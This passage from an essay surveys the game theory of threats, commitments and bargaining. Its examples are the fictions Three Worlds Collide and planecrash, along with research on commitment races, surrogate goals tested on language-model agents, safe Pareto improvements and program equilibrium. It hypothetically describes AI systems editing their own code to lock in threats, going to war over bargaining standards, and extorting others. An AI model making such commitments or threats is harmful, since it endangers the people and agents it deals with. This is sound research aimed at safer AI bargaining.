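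In this story, the humans cut themselves off from the Superhappies, although the reader who proposed the compatible-values rule remembers them denying the Babyeaters part of the universe. The Superhappies' values are much closer to humanity's than the Babyeaters' are, and the Confessor even says that humanity nearly took the Superhappies' path. Two agents can agree about almost everything and still have one disagreement that neither would settle for anything the other can offer.

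The explosion is denial because the humans only want to keep the Superhappies away. Another commenter suggested blackmail, with the humans threatening to use the supernova to cut off the Babyeaters unless the Superhappies left humanity alone. Both sides would hate to abandon the Babyeater children. The demand would be a warning if the humans would hate being transformed even more, and otherwise a threat. Akon had decided that he would rather be transformed than abandon the children, so he could make the demand only as a threat.

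The blackmail plan would also have revealed the weapon to a ship that the humans could not fight. Unlike a deterrent, which has to be known in advance, denial often works best as a surprise. But if the Superhappies had known that humans would sacrifice a planet to avoid being transformed, they might have offered better terms. As in Fearon's account of war, the humans could not safely share the information that could have led to a better deal.

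The plan also relied on the Superhappies not predicting it. They had predicted that their talks with the Babyeaters would fail, and one commenter pointed out that they might also have allowed for what the humans would do. If they had foreseen the Confessor's mutiny, they would presumably not have let the ship leave, just as a driver who predicts that a hitchhiker won't pay refuses him a ride.

The end of Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a simpler case of denial. Harry wipes the memories of his enemy Voldemort and turns him into a gemstone. He does this only to stop Voldemort from killing anyone else, not to influence him. The same reader attributes this to irreconcilable values, but Harry's inability to trust Voldemort to keep a bargain would be enough to explain it.

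### Keltham and the gods

Keltham, the hero of *planecrash*, is also willing to destroy a world, but he uses this to get a deal. In Golarion he learns that a large share of people are tortured forever in Hell after they die. Several gods or groups of gods could destroy the world, and the existing order is a compromise that they all prefer to destroying it. They understand decision theory, so they ignore anyone who threatens to destroy the world just to win concessions. But they will make concessions to someone who would really rather destroy it than leave it as it is, and they have ways of checking whether he would.

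Keltham meets this condition. He uses an artefact called the Starstone to become a minor god, and he uses physics that the other gods don't know to make weapons that could destroy the world. He then tells them he will destroy it if they can't reach an agreement. They agree to close Hell, to stop holding back mortal technology and to make a few easy improvements to people's lives.

Nethys, the god of knowledge, wants the same reforms, but he would rather have a world with Hell than no world. The same demand from him would therefore be a threat, and the other gods would ignore it. The table also includes Carissa, a wizard whom Keltham loved, and the cultists of Rovagug, an imprisoned god who would eat the universe if he escaped.

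| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keltham | A reformed world | No world | The world as it is |
| Nethys | A reformed world | The world as it is | No world |
| Carissa | A reformed world | The world as it is | No world |
| Gods who like the present order | The world as it is | A reformed world | No world |
| Cultists of Rovagug | No world | – | – |

The cultists are as sincere as Keltham, but the gods can't offer them anything they prefer to the end of the universe. Bargaining with Keltham works because both he and the gods prefer a reformed world to destruction.

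His sincerity justifies only some of the demands he might make. Suppose he values the world as it is at −50, its destruction at 0, the world with only Hell closed at 20, and the world with a full set of reforms at 60. He gains 50 by destroying the world if the gods refuse everything, but loses 20 by destroying it if they offer only to close Hell. Saying he will destroy the world unless they also make the other reforms would therefore be a threat, and by their own rule the gods could ignore it. He has to bargain for those reforms in some other way.

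The novel applies the same reasoning to an earlier and smaller ultimatum. The country of Osirion considers sending an envoy to its enemy Cheliax with a peace treaty, which the queen must sign within five minutes to save her country from destruction. The Osirians expect her to sign, but they accept that they can't send the envoy unless their ruler really prefers destroying Cheliax to his other options. Keltham, who would help them destroy it, must also be willing to go through with it, not just to help with the ultimatum.

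### Preferences made to order

If the gods make concessions to anyone who sincerely prefers destruction, Nethys could try to supply such a person. He might build or hire one, or persuade somebody that a world with Hell isn't worth keeping. That person would serve the same purpose as the program in the mechanical blackmail case.

In the novel, the gods judge a demand by who is behind it. If Keltham succeeded only because of Nethys, they would treat him as a pawn and his demand as a threat from Nethys, and they would refuse it. This policy is drastic, because a pawn with sincere preferences will destroy the world when they refuse. It makes sense only if it discourages Nethys from creating pawns.

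Whether it discourages him depends on what he could lose. Suppose that, compared with leaving things alone, the reforms are worth 10 to Nethys and the end of the world would cost him 100. If he thinks the gods will give in to a pawn with probability *q*, he gains on average from creating one only when

10*q* > 100(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be above about 91%. But somebody who would lose nothing if the world ended could profit from even a small chance that the gods would give in, so refusing would not discourage such a person.

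In the novel, Nethys is careful not to make Keltham his pawn. He intervenes only in ways the other major gods will approve of afterwards. For example, he limits the accidental damage and encourages Keltham to be friendlier in the final negotiations. He never removes an obstacle until Keltham has shown that he can overcome it himself.

This works in the story, but it leaves open how much help makes someone a pawn. Suppose Keltham has a 30% chance of succeeding alone and a 90% chance with Nethys's help. If he succeeds with that help, there is a two-thirds chance that he would have failed without it. The gods might reasonably treat his demand as partly his own and partly a threat from Nethys, but the world can't be partly destroyed to match. They could refuse some of the time, as Bob does with unfair offers, but each refusal would risk the world's destruction.

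The origin of Keltham's preferences is also uncertain. He suspects that a powerful and distant being sent him to Golarion because this took the fewest resources to stop something it objected to. If that being would itself rather destroy Golarion than leave Hell open, his demand is sincere even if the gods trace it back to that being. If it only wanted concessions, it is using him without his knowledge, and reading his mind would not reveal this.

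Every preference has a cause. In *the meeting of their minds*, a late part of *planecrash*, Carissa observes that any society raises children to share its values. She is wary of learning dath ilan's mental techniques because she thinks their purpose is to produce people who think like the dath ilani. Keltham's upbringing presumably helped make him prefer ending the world to tolerating Hell, but that alone doesn't make him a pawn. A better test is whether somebody gave him the preference in order to win concessions. The dath ilani who raised him weren't trying to influence Golarion's gods. If a government taught its children to hate a neighbouring country so that it could demand more in negotiations, their hatred would fail this test.

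An agent can also deliberately acquire new preferences. Suppose Alice does not mind Bob building a dam, but could train herself to hate it as much as a loss of 6. If they then split the gains evenly, Bob will pay her 6.5 to let him build, all of which is profit by her original values. If they fail to agree, she will spend 2 on suing him over a dam that did not bother her before the training. By her original values, the training is worthwhile if the chance of a deal is above 2/8.5, or about 24%.

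*The meeting of their minds* argues that ideal agents almost never change their own values in this way. An agent with new values will sometimes make choices that are bad by its old ones, like Alice's pointless lawsuit, so it should expect a loss. Alice seems to be a counterexample, because her new hatred earns her more than it costs. The novel answers that an ideal agent that would benefit from predictably doing something can just predictably do it, so Alice could adopt a policy of suing without learning to hate the dam. That policy would plainly be a threat, and Bob should not be more willing to pay her just because she has changed her feelings to match it.

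This is why Keltham refuses to dull the pain he feels at the thought of killing trillions of innocent people, though he has the power to do so. Dulling it would make him willing to destroy the world in more circumstances. Pharasma, the goddess whose creation he wants to change, might then conclude that he had altered himself to extort concessions from her. He worries that she might be right, because his original self might have backed out at the last moment, or might have dulled the pain only because he expected her to give in.

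So he leaves the feelings in place and keeps looking for an alternative. Magic later makes him wise enough to think about the plan without pain, but he intends to let the pain return before he makes his final decision. He also limits how far he repairs his damaged personality, in case the repaired version would no longer have the original Keltham's reasons. Protecting those reasons harms him badly, and he ends up thinking of himself as something built from the remains of his former self.

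Keltham and Carissa can read each other's minds, and the gods have their own ways to check what Keltham would do. But examining a mind may not be enough, because an extortionist could hire a hypnotist, like the one in Parfit's example, to give him a preference for destruction and make him forget the arrangement. He would then pass any test of sincerity, so the gods would also need to check his history.

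Human negotiators usually have neither kind of evidence. They hear someone claim to prefer disaster to compromise, and they know that the claim brings concessions whether or not it is true. People can also gradually talk themselves into a preference without deciding to. A strike leader who exaggerates how much the workers hate an offer may come to hate it himself. The employer can't tell how much of this hatred would exist if nobody could gain from it, and the leader may not know either.

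An odd preference can be a sign of extortion. The dath ilani would let aliens destroy the universe rather than pay them 5 dollars to spare it. Paying would be an excellent bargain if the aliens really preferred no universe to one in which they were 5 dollars poorer. But hardly any natural history would produce that preference, and it fits exactly what a target would be able and willing to pay, so it seems much more likely that somebody designed it to extort money. Keltham's hatred of Hell looks less suspicious because many people would object to eternal torture whether or not anyone would pay them to stop objecting.

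### Is a sincere demand morally better?

Keltham's warning to the gods differs from such a threat in one respect. Anderson argued that part of what is wrong with a threat is how it treats the target. Someone who would gain nothing from an act except another person's obedience is using the prospect of harm as a tool. Keltham objects to Hell and would destroy the world over it even if the gods could not respond, so telling them gives them a chance to prevent this. They would be worse off if he acted without warning.

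Keltham's wish to carry out the act does not make it any better. A robber who would enjoy shooting his victim is more sincere than one who would hate to, but he is not a better person, and most people would rather meet the reluctant one. Nethys is like the reluctant robber. He could demand the reforms only as a threat, since he would not want to kill everybody if the gods refused. If we judge a threat by the wrongness of the threatened act, as Berman suggests, then Keltham's demand is as bad as Nethys's would be, and Keltham is more likely to carry out the act.

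In *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham accepts that his plan has "simply the moral meaning of him destroying Creation", and he will take no credit if another god prevents the destruction. Unlike Kavka's good leader, who sincerely intends to retaliate but thinks it would be wrong to do so, Keltham believes that destroying the world would be better than leaving Hell as it is. His moral case depends on whether he is right.

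Carissa thinks Keltham is wrong. She wants to overthrow Hell too, but she believes that ceasing to exist is far worse than going there. Keltham suspects that people who die in Golarion may continue somewhere else, as he did, though perhaps somewhere just as unpleasant. Carissa replies that if someone vanishes from a billion universes and a copy appears in another, almost everything that mattered is gone. Some of the people he wants to rescue may agree with her, yet he is deciding for all of them. He is honest about his own preferences, but he can't infer theirs from his own.

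The second ending of *Three Worlds Collide* has the same difficulty. The crew sincerely hate the Superhappies' plan, and they die to stop it. But they also kill billions of people, most of whom never had a chance to say whether they would rather die or live without pain. The president of Huygens demands nine hours to evacuate the planet, and her own Confessor knocks her unconscious. The crew could be right despite her objection, but they can't answer it by pointing to their sincerity.

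A policy of making concessions only to sincere agents also has a drawback, which is that it gives the most influence to whoever finds the present world least worth keeping. Nethys and Keltham want the same reforms, and people in Hell need them no matter who asks. Yet the gods would refuse Nethys and give in to Keltham, because only Keltham could bear to see the world destroyed. The policy is reasonable for gods who want to discourage threats, but it would also make a cultist of Rovagug eligible for concessions if he could settle for half the universe.

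## Why might well-informed agents still carry out threats?

The gods in *planecrash* can check what Keltham would really do, and they make a deal before he destroys anything. Yudkowsky and some of his readers expect sufficiently capable agents in the real world to reach such deals too. They think such an agent would aim for a fair division and accept worse terms only with a probability low enough that nobody gains by demanding them. Other capable agents would foresee this and have no reason to threaten it. They would also have no reason to rush to commit to an unfair demand, because an early commitment would get the same response as a late one.

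A threatener loses by making a threat if it knows that its target follows this rule. But it may not learn about the rule, or take it into account, before it fixes its own policy.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents who judge acts purely by their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters more. When two such agents have to divide something, a race can develop:

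1. Bob will adapt to any commitment he knows Alice has made. If she commits to demanding 90% and he learns of it in time, he settles for 10%.
2. Alice would adapt to Bob's commitments in the same way, so each wants to commit before learning what the other has done.
3. Each would choose a better commitment after more thought, but while they think, they may learn of the other's commitment and have to adapt to it.
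4. Both therefore commit early, in ignorance of each other. If their demands add up to more than 100%, there is no deal, and both carry out whatever they said they would do.

Whether Alice has to adapt to Bob's commitment depends on what she knows about it when she makes her own, not on who commits first. She could commit years after him and still not have to adapt, provided she had avoided finding out what he did. If she is good at predicting others, even thinking about Bob is risky, because working out his demand weakens her position as much as hearing it.

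Agents can end up carrying out threats even when their demands are not greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. For the other, the threshold is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

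These standards can be very close. In the earlier example, where Alice and Bob divide 10 dollars and her utility is the square root of her dollars, Nash's solution gave her $3.33 and him $6.67. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give her $3.82. If she insists on $3.82 and he insists on $6.67, each thinks the other's demand is unfair. Their demands exceed the total by 49 cents, and they lose all 10 dollars.

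Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresaw the problem and wanted to think longer would stop too soon, because of the pressure to commit. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans, who often can't bind themselves to a threat. For example, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to commit herself. An AI system could do so by editing its code, others might find its commitments easier to believe, and some systems might be hard to retaliate against. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

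A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that a superintelligent agent could resist other agents' influence by not simulating them until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster. Waiting to simulate others protects an agent from their influence, but two agents who both wait are the most likely to make incompatible demands.

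### Risks worth taking in advance

DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a policy can be best given what an agent knows when choosing it and still turn out badly. Very intelligent agents might therefore end up fighting even though both sides would have preferred some deal.

In the first version of Chicken described earlier, both drivers get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4. If Alice thinks Bob will swerve with 80% probability, going straight is worth 3.2 to her on average and swerving only 2.8. If Bob thinks the same about her, both go straight and crash. Accurate beliefs would not always prevent this, because drivers still sometimes crash in the equilibrium where both choose at random and know each other's odds of swerving.

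Alice could try to learn Bob's plan before choosing. But if he knows she will respond to his plan, he can plan to go straight, so she may prefer not to learn it.

DiGiovanni thinks people underestimate this problem because they have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, both players would like to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and programs that can read each other's code can arrange it. But the drivers in Chicken disagree about which good outcome they want, and a better ability to make commitments doesn't resolve that disagreement.

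He also doubts that committing to a fair demand would solve the problem, because this works only if the other side does the same or adapts. An FDT agent cannot count on its own choice of a fair demand to settle what other capable agents will choose. Two agents can both accept FDT and still start from different beliefs, notice different evidence or approximate the theory in different ways. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents. An agent used to pushovers will have found that large demands work, while one used to hardliners will have learned to be careful. In such cases, Alice can infer little about Bob's decision from her own decision to be fair.

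An updateless agent can do what it would have wanted to commit to earlier, so it needn't rush into a commitment before considering all the possible ideas of fairness. But if learning Bob's demand would weaken Alice's position, an updateless Alice may choose to ignore it, and an updateless Bob may ignore hers. They are then playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and they may not have started with the same beliefs.

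An older proposal by Yudkowsky tries to limit the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, for example 100 for itself and 100 for the other. It then lists fallbacks that are slightly worse for both and increasingly unfair to itself, such as 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The agents settle on the outcome where their lists meet. If the other agent's list is fixed, an agent gains nothing by starting from a greedier idea of fairness.

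DiGiovanni objects that an agent may not want to take part in the procedure. In his example, two AIs, Clippy and Friendly, have conflicting values. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down rather than fight. If they adopt the procedure, Friendly will no longer fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out, which is harder than verifying what Friendly does.

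None of this shows that fights would be common. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one. When a commenter asked why people shouldn't leave the problem to future AI systems, he answered that early systems might face such choices before they are good at making them, and that their makers might build in bad commitments.

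### The threatener can refuse to listen too

A target can ignore threats so that threateners learn to leave it alone, but a threatener can likewise carry out threats despite refusals so that targets learn to give in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that even two agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly have no obvious solution to this problem. The threatener might back down because it foresees that the target will refuse, but it is just as plausible that the target will give in because it foresees that the threatener will carry out the threat.

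Suppose again that Alice can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000. Each can be flexible or firm, where being firm means ignoring the other's policy. Suppose also that if both are flexible, they haggle and Bob pays $500. The first number in each cell is Alice's gain and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob is firm and refuses | Bob is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is firm and threatens | −500, −10,000 | 1,000, −1,000 |
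| Alice is flexible | 0, 0 | 500, −500 |

This is another game of Chicken. Each side does best if it alone is firm, and both do worst if neither is flexible. Alice does better by being firm if she thinks Bob is more than 50% likely to be flexible. Bob has much more to lose, so he does better by being firm only if he thinks Alice is more than about 95% likely to be flexible.

Better prediction does not necessarily help either side. If Bob can predict Alice but she can't predict him, she can make a commitment knowing that he will see it, but he can't show her his. Some people have therefore argued that the worse predictor has the advantage.

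Other facts may favour the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that targets could form coalitions to punish anyone who threatens a member. A threatener has no equally natural allies, since other threateners are after the same money. An updateless agent may also reason that it could have been on either side of a threat. With the figures above, suppose nine threats in ten succeed and the threatener carries out the tenth. Threateners gain 850 dollars on average and targets lose 1,900, so an agent with an even chance of being either loses 525 dollars on average and would prefer a world without threats. That preference gives it a reason to refrain from making threats only if its choice is correlated with other agents' choices, and an agent that is sure it will never be a target may not care.

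### Boulders

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, raised a different objection to ignoring threats. You swerve if a boulder rolls towards your car, or if an animal too simple to model your policy charges at it. But if agents give way to things that can't respond to their policies, a threatener has a reason to make itself as unresponsive as possible.

Defenders of refusal reply that the boulder's origin matters. If rain loosened it, refusing to swerve won't prevent the next one. If somebody rolled it because they expected drivers to swerve, swerving encourages more boulders, so an agent should refuse to swerve even though the boulder itself is mindless. The same applies to someone who makes himself as unresponsive as a boulder, or who sends a clerk with no authority to negotiate. The gods in *planecrash* apply a similar rule when they ask whether Keltham is someone's pawn.

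This answers the objection in principle, but it works only if the driver knows where the boulder came from. Suppose he can't tell, and he loses 1 by swerving and 100 by colliding. If he never swerves, nobody will send boulders, but he will lose 100 to each natural one. If he always swerves, he will lose 1 to each boulder, natural or sent. Never swerving is better only if his swerving would attract more than 99 sent boulders for every natural one. A threatener who can make threats look like natural hazards is therefore fairly safe from this kind of refusal.

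### Surrogate goals

Since nobody has shown that threats will stop, some researchers have looked for ways to make them less harmful when they fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one such method in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, named the method "surrogate goals". The target adopts a new goal that it wouldn't otherwise care about, in the hope that threats will be aimed at this goal instead of at what matters to it.

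*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has handed his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend 100 dollars on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she has wasted her money and Bob's business suffers.

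Bob now instructs his agent to care about Alice burning 100 dollars exactly as much as it cares about her spending 100 dollars on the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses, she burns 100 dollars and Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in sales, while leaving the market would cost him $400 and earn Alice $300. Suppose also that his agent gives in to 70% of threats.

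| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, when Alice threatens advertisements | −$400 | −$1,000 | −$580 |
| Bob, when Alice threatens to burn money | −$400 | $0 | −$280 |
| Alice, with either threat | $300 | −$100 | $180 |

Bob saves 300 dollars on average, and Alice does exactly as well as before. Her payoff must stay the same because she chooses which threat to make. If Bob's agent gave in to money-burning only 60% of the time, that threat would earn her 140 dollars on average, and she would go back to threatening Bob with advertisements. If the agent gave in more often than before, threatening Bob would become more profitable. Baumann calls the requirement that the threatener be no better or worse off "threatener-neutrality".

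With exact neutrality, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats to run advertisements. If the agent gave in 69% of the time, threatening to run advertisements would earn her 176 dollars instead of 180. But if she never notices the surrogate goal, Bob has changed how his agent handles ordinary threats without gaining anything.

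Alice must also believe that the agent will treat the two threats alike, even though only one of them can hurt Bob and he has an obvious motive to pretend that it will. The agent must not pursue its new goal in other settings, for instance by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes.

Private information makes neutrality harder to achieve, as Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. He later modelled the problem mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), where the threatener knows more than the target about how much each threat would harm the threatener, for example by damaging her reputation. If burning money in public would make Alice look ridiculous, she will prefer to threaten Bob with advertisements. If advertisements would anger her own customers, burning money gives her a threat that harms her less than the one she had before,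 and she may threaten Bob when she would otherwise have left him alone.

Surrogate goals are a little like the made-to-order preferences that worried the gods in *planecrash*, since agents adopt both for strategic reasons. But Bob's new goal doesn't help him extract anything from Alice, so she has no reason to punish him for adopting it.

### Tests with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario has a second version in which the threatener would instead burn the same amount of its own money, and a third in which it threatens to do something pointless, such as spend 100 dollars on pineapple pizzas.

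The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, here to make the model answer both kinds of threat alike;
- a three-step procedure that detects a money-burning threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and passes only the translation to the model for a decision;
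- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to translate.

The three-step procedure runs each step in a separate conversation, so the model decides without the information that the threat was harmless to its user. That information might make it less likely to give in.

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure both matched the models' usual responses closely, and the simple prompt did much worse. To look for side effects, the researchers used another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they did not. The three-step procedure also had little or no effect on tests of general ability.

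These results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, at least when it has only two possible responses. They don't show that a threatener would believe the model does this and switch to burning money, because no threatener took part. The models were also old by 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and it refused so many translation requests that the three-step procedure produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

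In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers also had to write prompts that corrected both behaviours before they could test anything.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) set out in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine people who each have a representative play a game for them. By default, the people would tell their representatives to play as well as they can. They could instead agree on new instructions, which might rule out some moves or tell the representatives to value outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they are certain to leave nobody worse off than the default would, and can leave somebody better off.

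The people don't need to know how their representatives would have played. This matters in Chicken, because a driver who expects the other to swerve will see an agreement to toss a coin as a loss, and every driver has a reason to claim to expect that.

Being certain of an improvement without knowing how the game would go requires assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another. The usual assumptions are that players never choose a move if another move would be better for them whatever the other players do, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs.

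*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Besides going straight or swerving, Bob can concede, which gives Alice 8 and himself 0. He would never do this by default because swerving is always better for him. Before the game, Alice and Bob agree to write "straight" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices at the same time, and then do whatever their agreement prescribes. They can also pay each other.

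| What they write | Original payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "straight" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice "straight", Bob "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice "swerve", Bob "straight" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if Alice writes "straight" and Bob writes "swerve", he concedes and she pays him 3 of her 8. If both write "straight", they draw lots: they crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

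The agreement keeps some chance of a crash because if writing "straight" became safe, both drivers would write it more often, and one who would have got 5 by default might end up with less. Under the agreement, each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged. In both games, going straight is the better choice only if the other driver will swerve with probability above 5/6. Each driver can therefore expect the other to choose as before, and no combination of choices leaves either worse off.

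Without the option to concede, no outcome in this game gives the drivers a combined payoff above 6, and they can't safely improve on the game by paying each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the drivers sell a financial contract to an outsider. If both write "straight", they avoid the crash but pay the outsider a total of 24, which leaves them with −9 each, the same as if they had crashed. The outsider pays them in advance for the chance to receive this money. If each writes "straight" one time in six, the contract is worth 2/3 on average, and selling it at that price raises the drivers' combined average from 5⅓ to 6. The drivers must not make further commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to be reckless.

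To see how often such agreements are possible, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Paper-and-payment agreements produced safe improvements substantially more often than earlier methods did. Because real disputes differ from randomly generated games, this is better evidence about how the methods compare than about how often they would help in practice.

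The players also have to trust each other to do what the agreement prescribes. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use a certain move. The players may also need to bargain over which safe improvement to adopt, since a game may have many, some better for Alice and others for Bob. Allowing payments tends to make this harder.

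### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial answer to the problem of choosing among improvements. In their setting, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts. Each player does what seems best given their beliefs about the other, and those beliefs may be wrong.

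In one example, two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, they arrange no meeting and both people get 0. Alice thinks Bob's program will probably give way to one that always insists on slot 1, so she submits such a program. Bob makes the same mistake about Alice's program and submits one that always insists on slot 2, so both get 0.

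A renegotiating program adds a second stage. It computes what its own default program and the other player's would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs specify the same better outcome, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it follows its default. Here, both programs could replace any clash with slot 3, which gives each player 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players will always be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee each of them the lowest payoff they could get from any outcome that wastes nothing. In the meeting game, only slots 1 and 2 waste nothing, and each player's lower payoff from those two slots is 1. Being willing to renegotiate that far doesn't expose anyone to a worse deal, however hard the other side bargains. Players can still fail to agree on anything better, so the guarantee goes no further.

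The proof requires the players to read each other's programs exactly and to recognise renegotiating programs. Each must also be certain that the other won't treat a renegotiating program worse than the default program inside it. Clippy worried that this kind of assumption would fail with Friendly.

It could fail in the meeting game too. Without renegotiation, a player who insists on their favourite slot risks getting 0, while one who gives way can get 1. With renegotiation, insisting never brings less than 1, so neither player has any reason to give way. They will never miss the meeting, but they may always end up in slot 3, even if Bob would have given way without renegotiation and let Alice get a payoff of 3.

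## Can agents that never communicate trade with or threaten one another?

The renegotiating programs in the meeting game can read each other's code. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob live in galaxies so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. Neither can make an offer, inspect the other, or find out afterwards what the other did. Some decision theorists think they could still trade. They call this acausal trade, because neither agent's action affects the other.

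### Gardens and music

Suppose Alice wants the universe to contain music and Bob wants it to contain gardens, and neither cares where. Alice's galaxy is better suited to gardens, and Bob's to music. With a year's work, Alice can make either music worth 1 to her or gardens worth 3 to Bob. Bob can make either gardens worth 1 to him or music worth 3 to Alice. If each makes what the other wants, both get 3. If neither does, both get 1. If only one does, that one gets 0 and the other 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma between players who can't see, hear or punish each other.

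Alice must care about music she will never hear, since otherwise Bob has no way to pay her. She also needs a reason to think that his choice goes with hers. Let *p* be the probability that Bob makes music if Alice makes gardens, and *q* the probability that he makes it if she doesn't. Making gardens is then worth 3*p* to her, and making her own music is worth 1 + 3*q*, so she should make gardens when

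*p* − *q* > 1/3

As in the twin dilemma, a CDT agent treats *p* and *q* as equal and never does this, while EDT and FDT agents may think *p* and *q* differ.

Alice may also doubt that Bob exists or knows what she likes. Say that he exists with probability *e* and that, if he tries to help, he makes something she wants with probability *w*. The condition becomes

*e* × *w* × (*p* − *q*) > 1/3

If *e* and *w* are both 80%, *p* − *q* must be above about 0.52. If both are 50%, she shouldn't make gardens even if Bob would certainly match her choice. So to trade with one particular stranger, she has to know a lot about him without ever having heard from him.

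Bob's choice could be correlated with Alice's because they think alike, as the twins do, or because each can predict the other. Prediction seems to lead to a regress, since Bob's forecast of Alice depends on her forecast of him, which depends on his forecast of her.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied this regress in games played by programs that read each other's code, as in the meeting game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. The standard example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four separate works describe it, the first from 1984. If Bob submits this program, Alice gets 3 by submitting a copy and at most 1 by submitting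 anything else.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's main theorem. Programs can support any average payoffs that the players could reach by acting independently, provided that each player gets at least what they could secure while the others tried to hold them down. In the garden game that minimum is 1, so the programs could have Alice always make gardens while Bob makes music only 60% of the time, which gives her 1.8 and him 3.4. She would accept even a third of the time if Bob would otherwise never make any. Because readable code makes many different deals possible, Alice and Bob still have to agree on one.

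Checking for identical code is also fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one of the programs is enough to make the other defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call a program that makes this check CliqueBot, and expect a population of them to split into warring cliques. Looser checks can lead a program to cooperate with one that defects. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which some programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

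### A proof that the other will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues replace the identity check with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. If the proof system never proves anything false, nobody can exploit FairBot. It is much less clear what two FairBots do when they meet, because each seems to need the other to cooperate first.

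They cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. A proof system such as ordinary arithmetic can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem concerns what happens when it can prove this about one particular statement. If the system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Write A for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument, as Barasz and colleagues give it, goes like this:

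1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then each half is provable.
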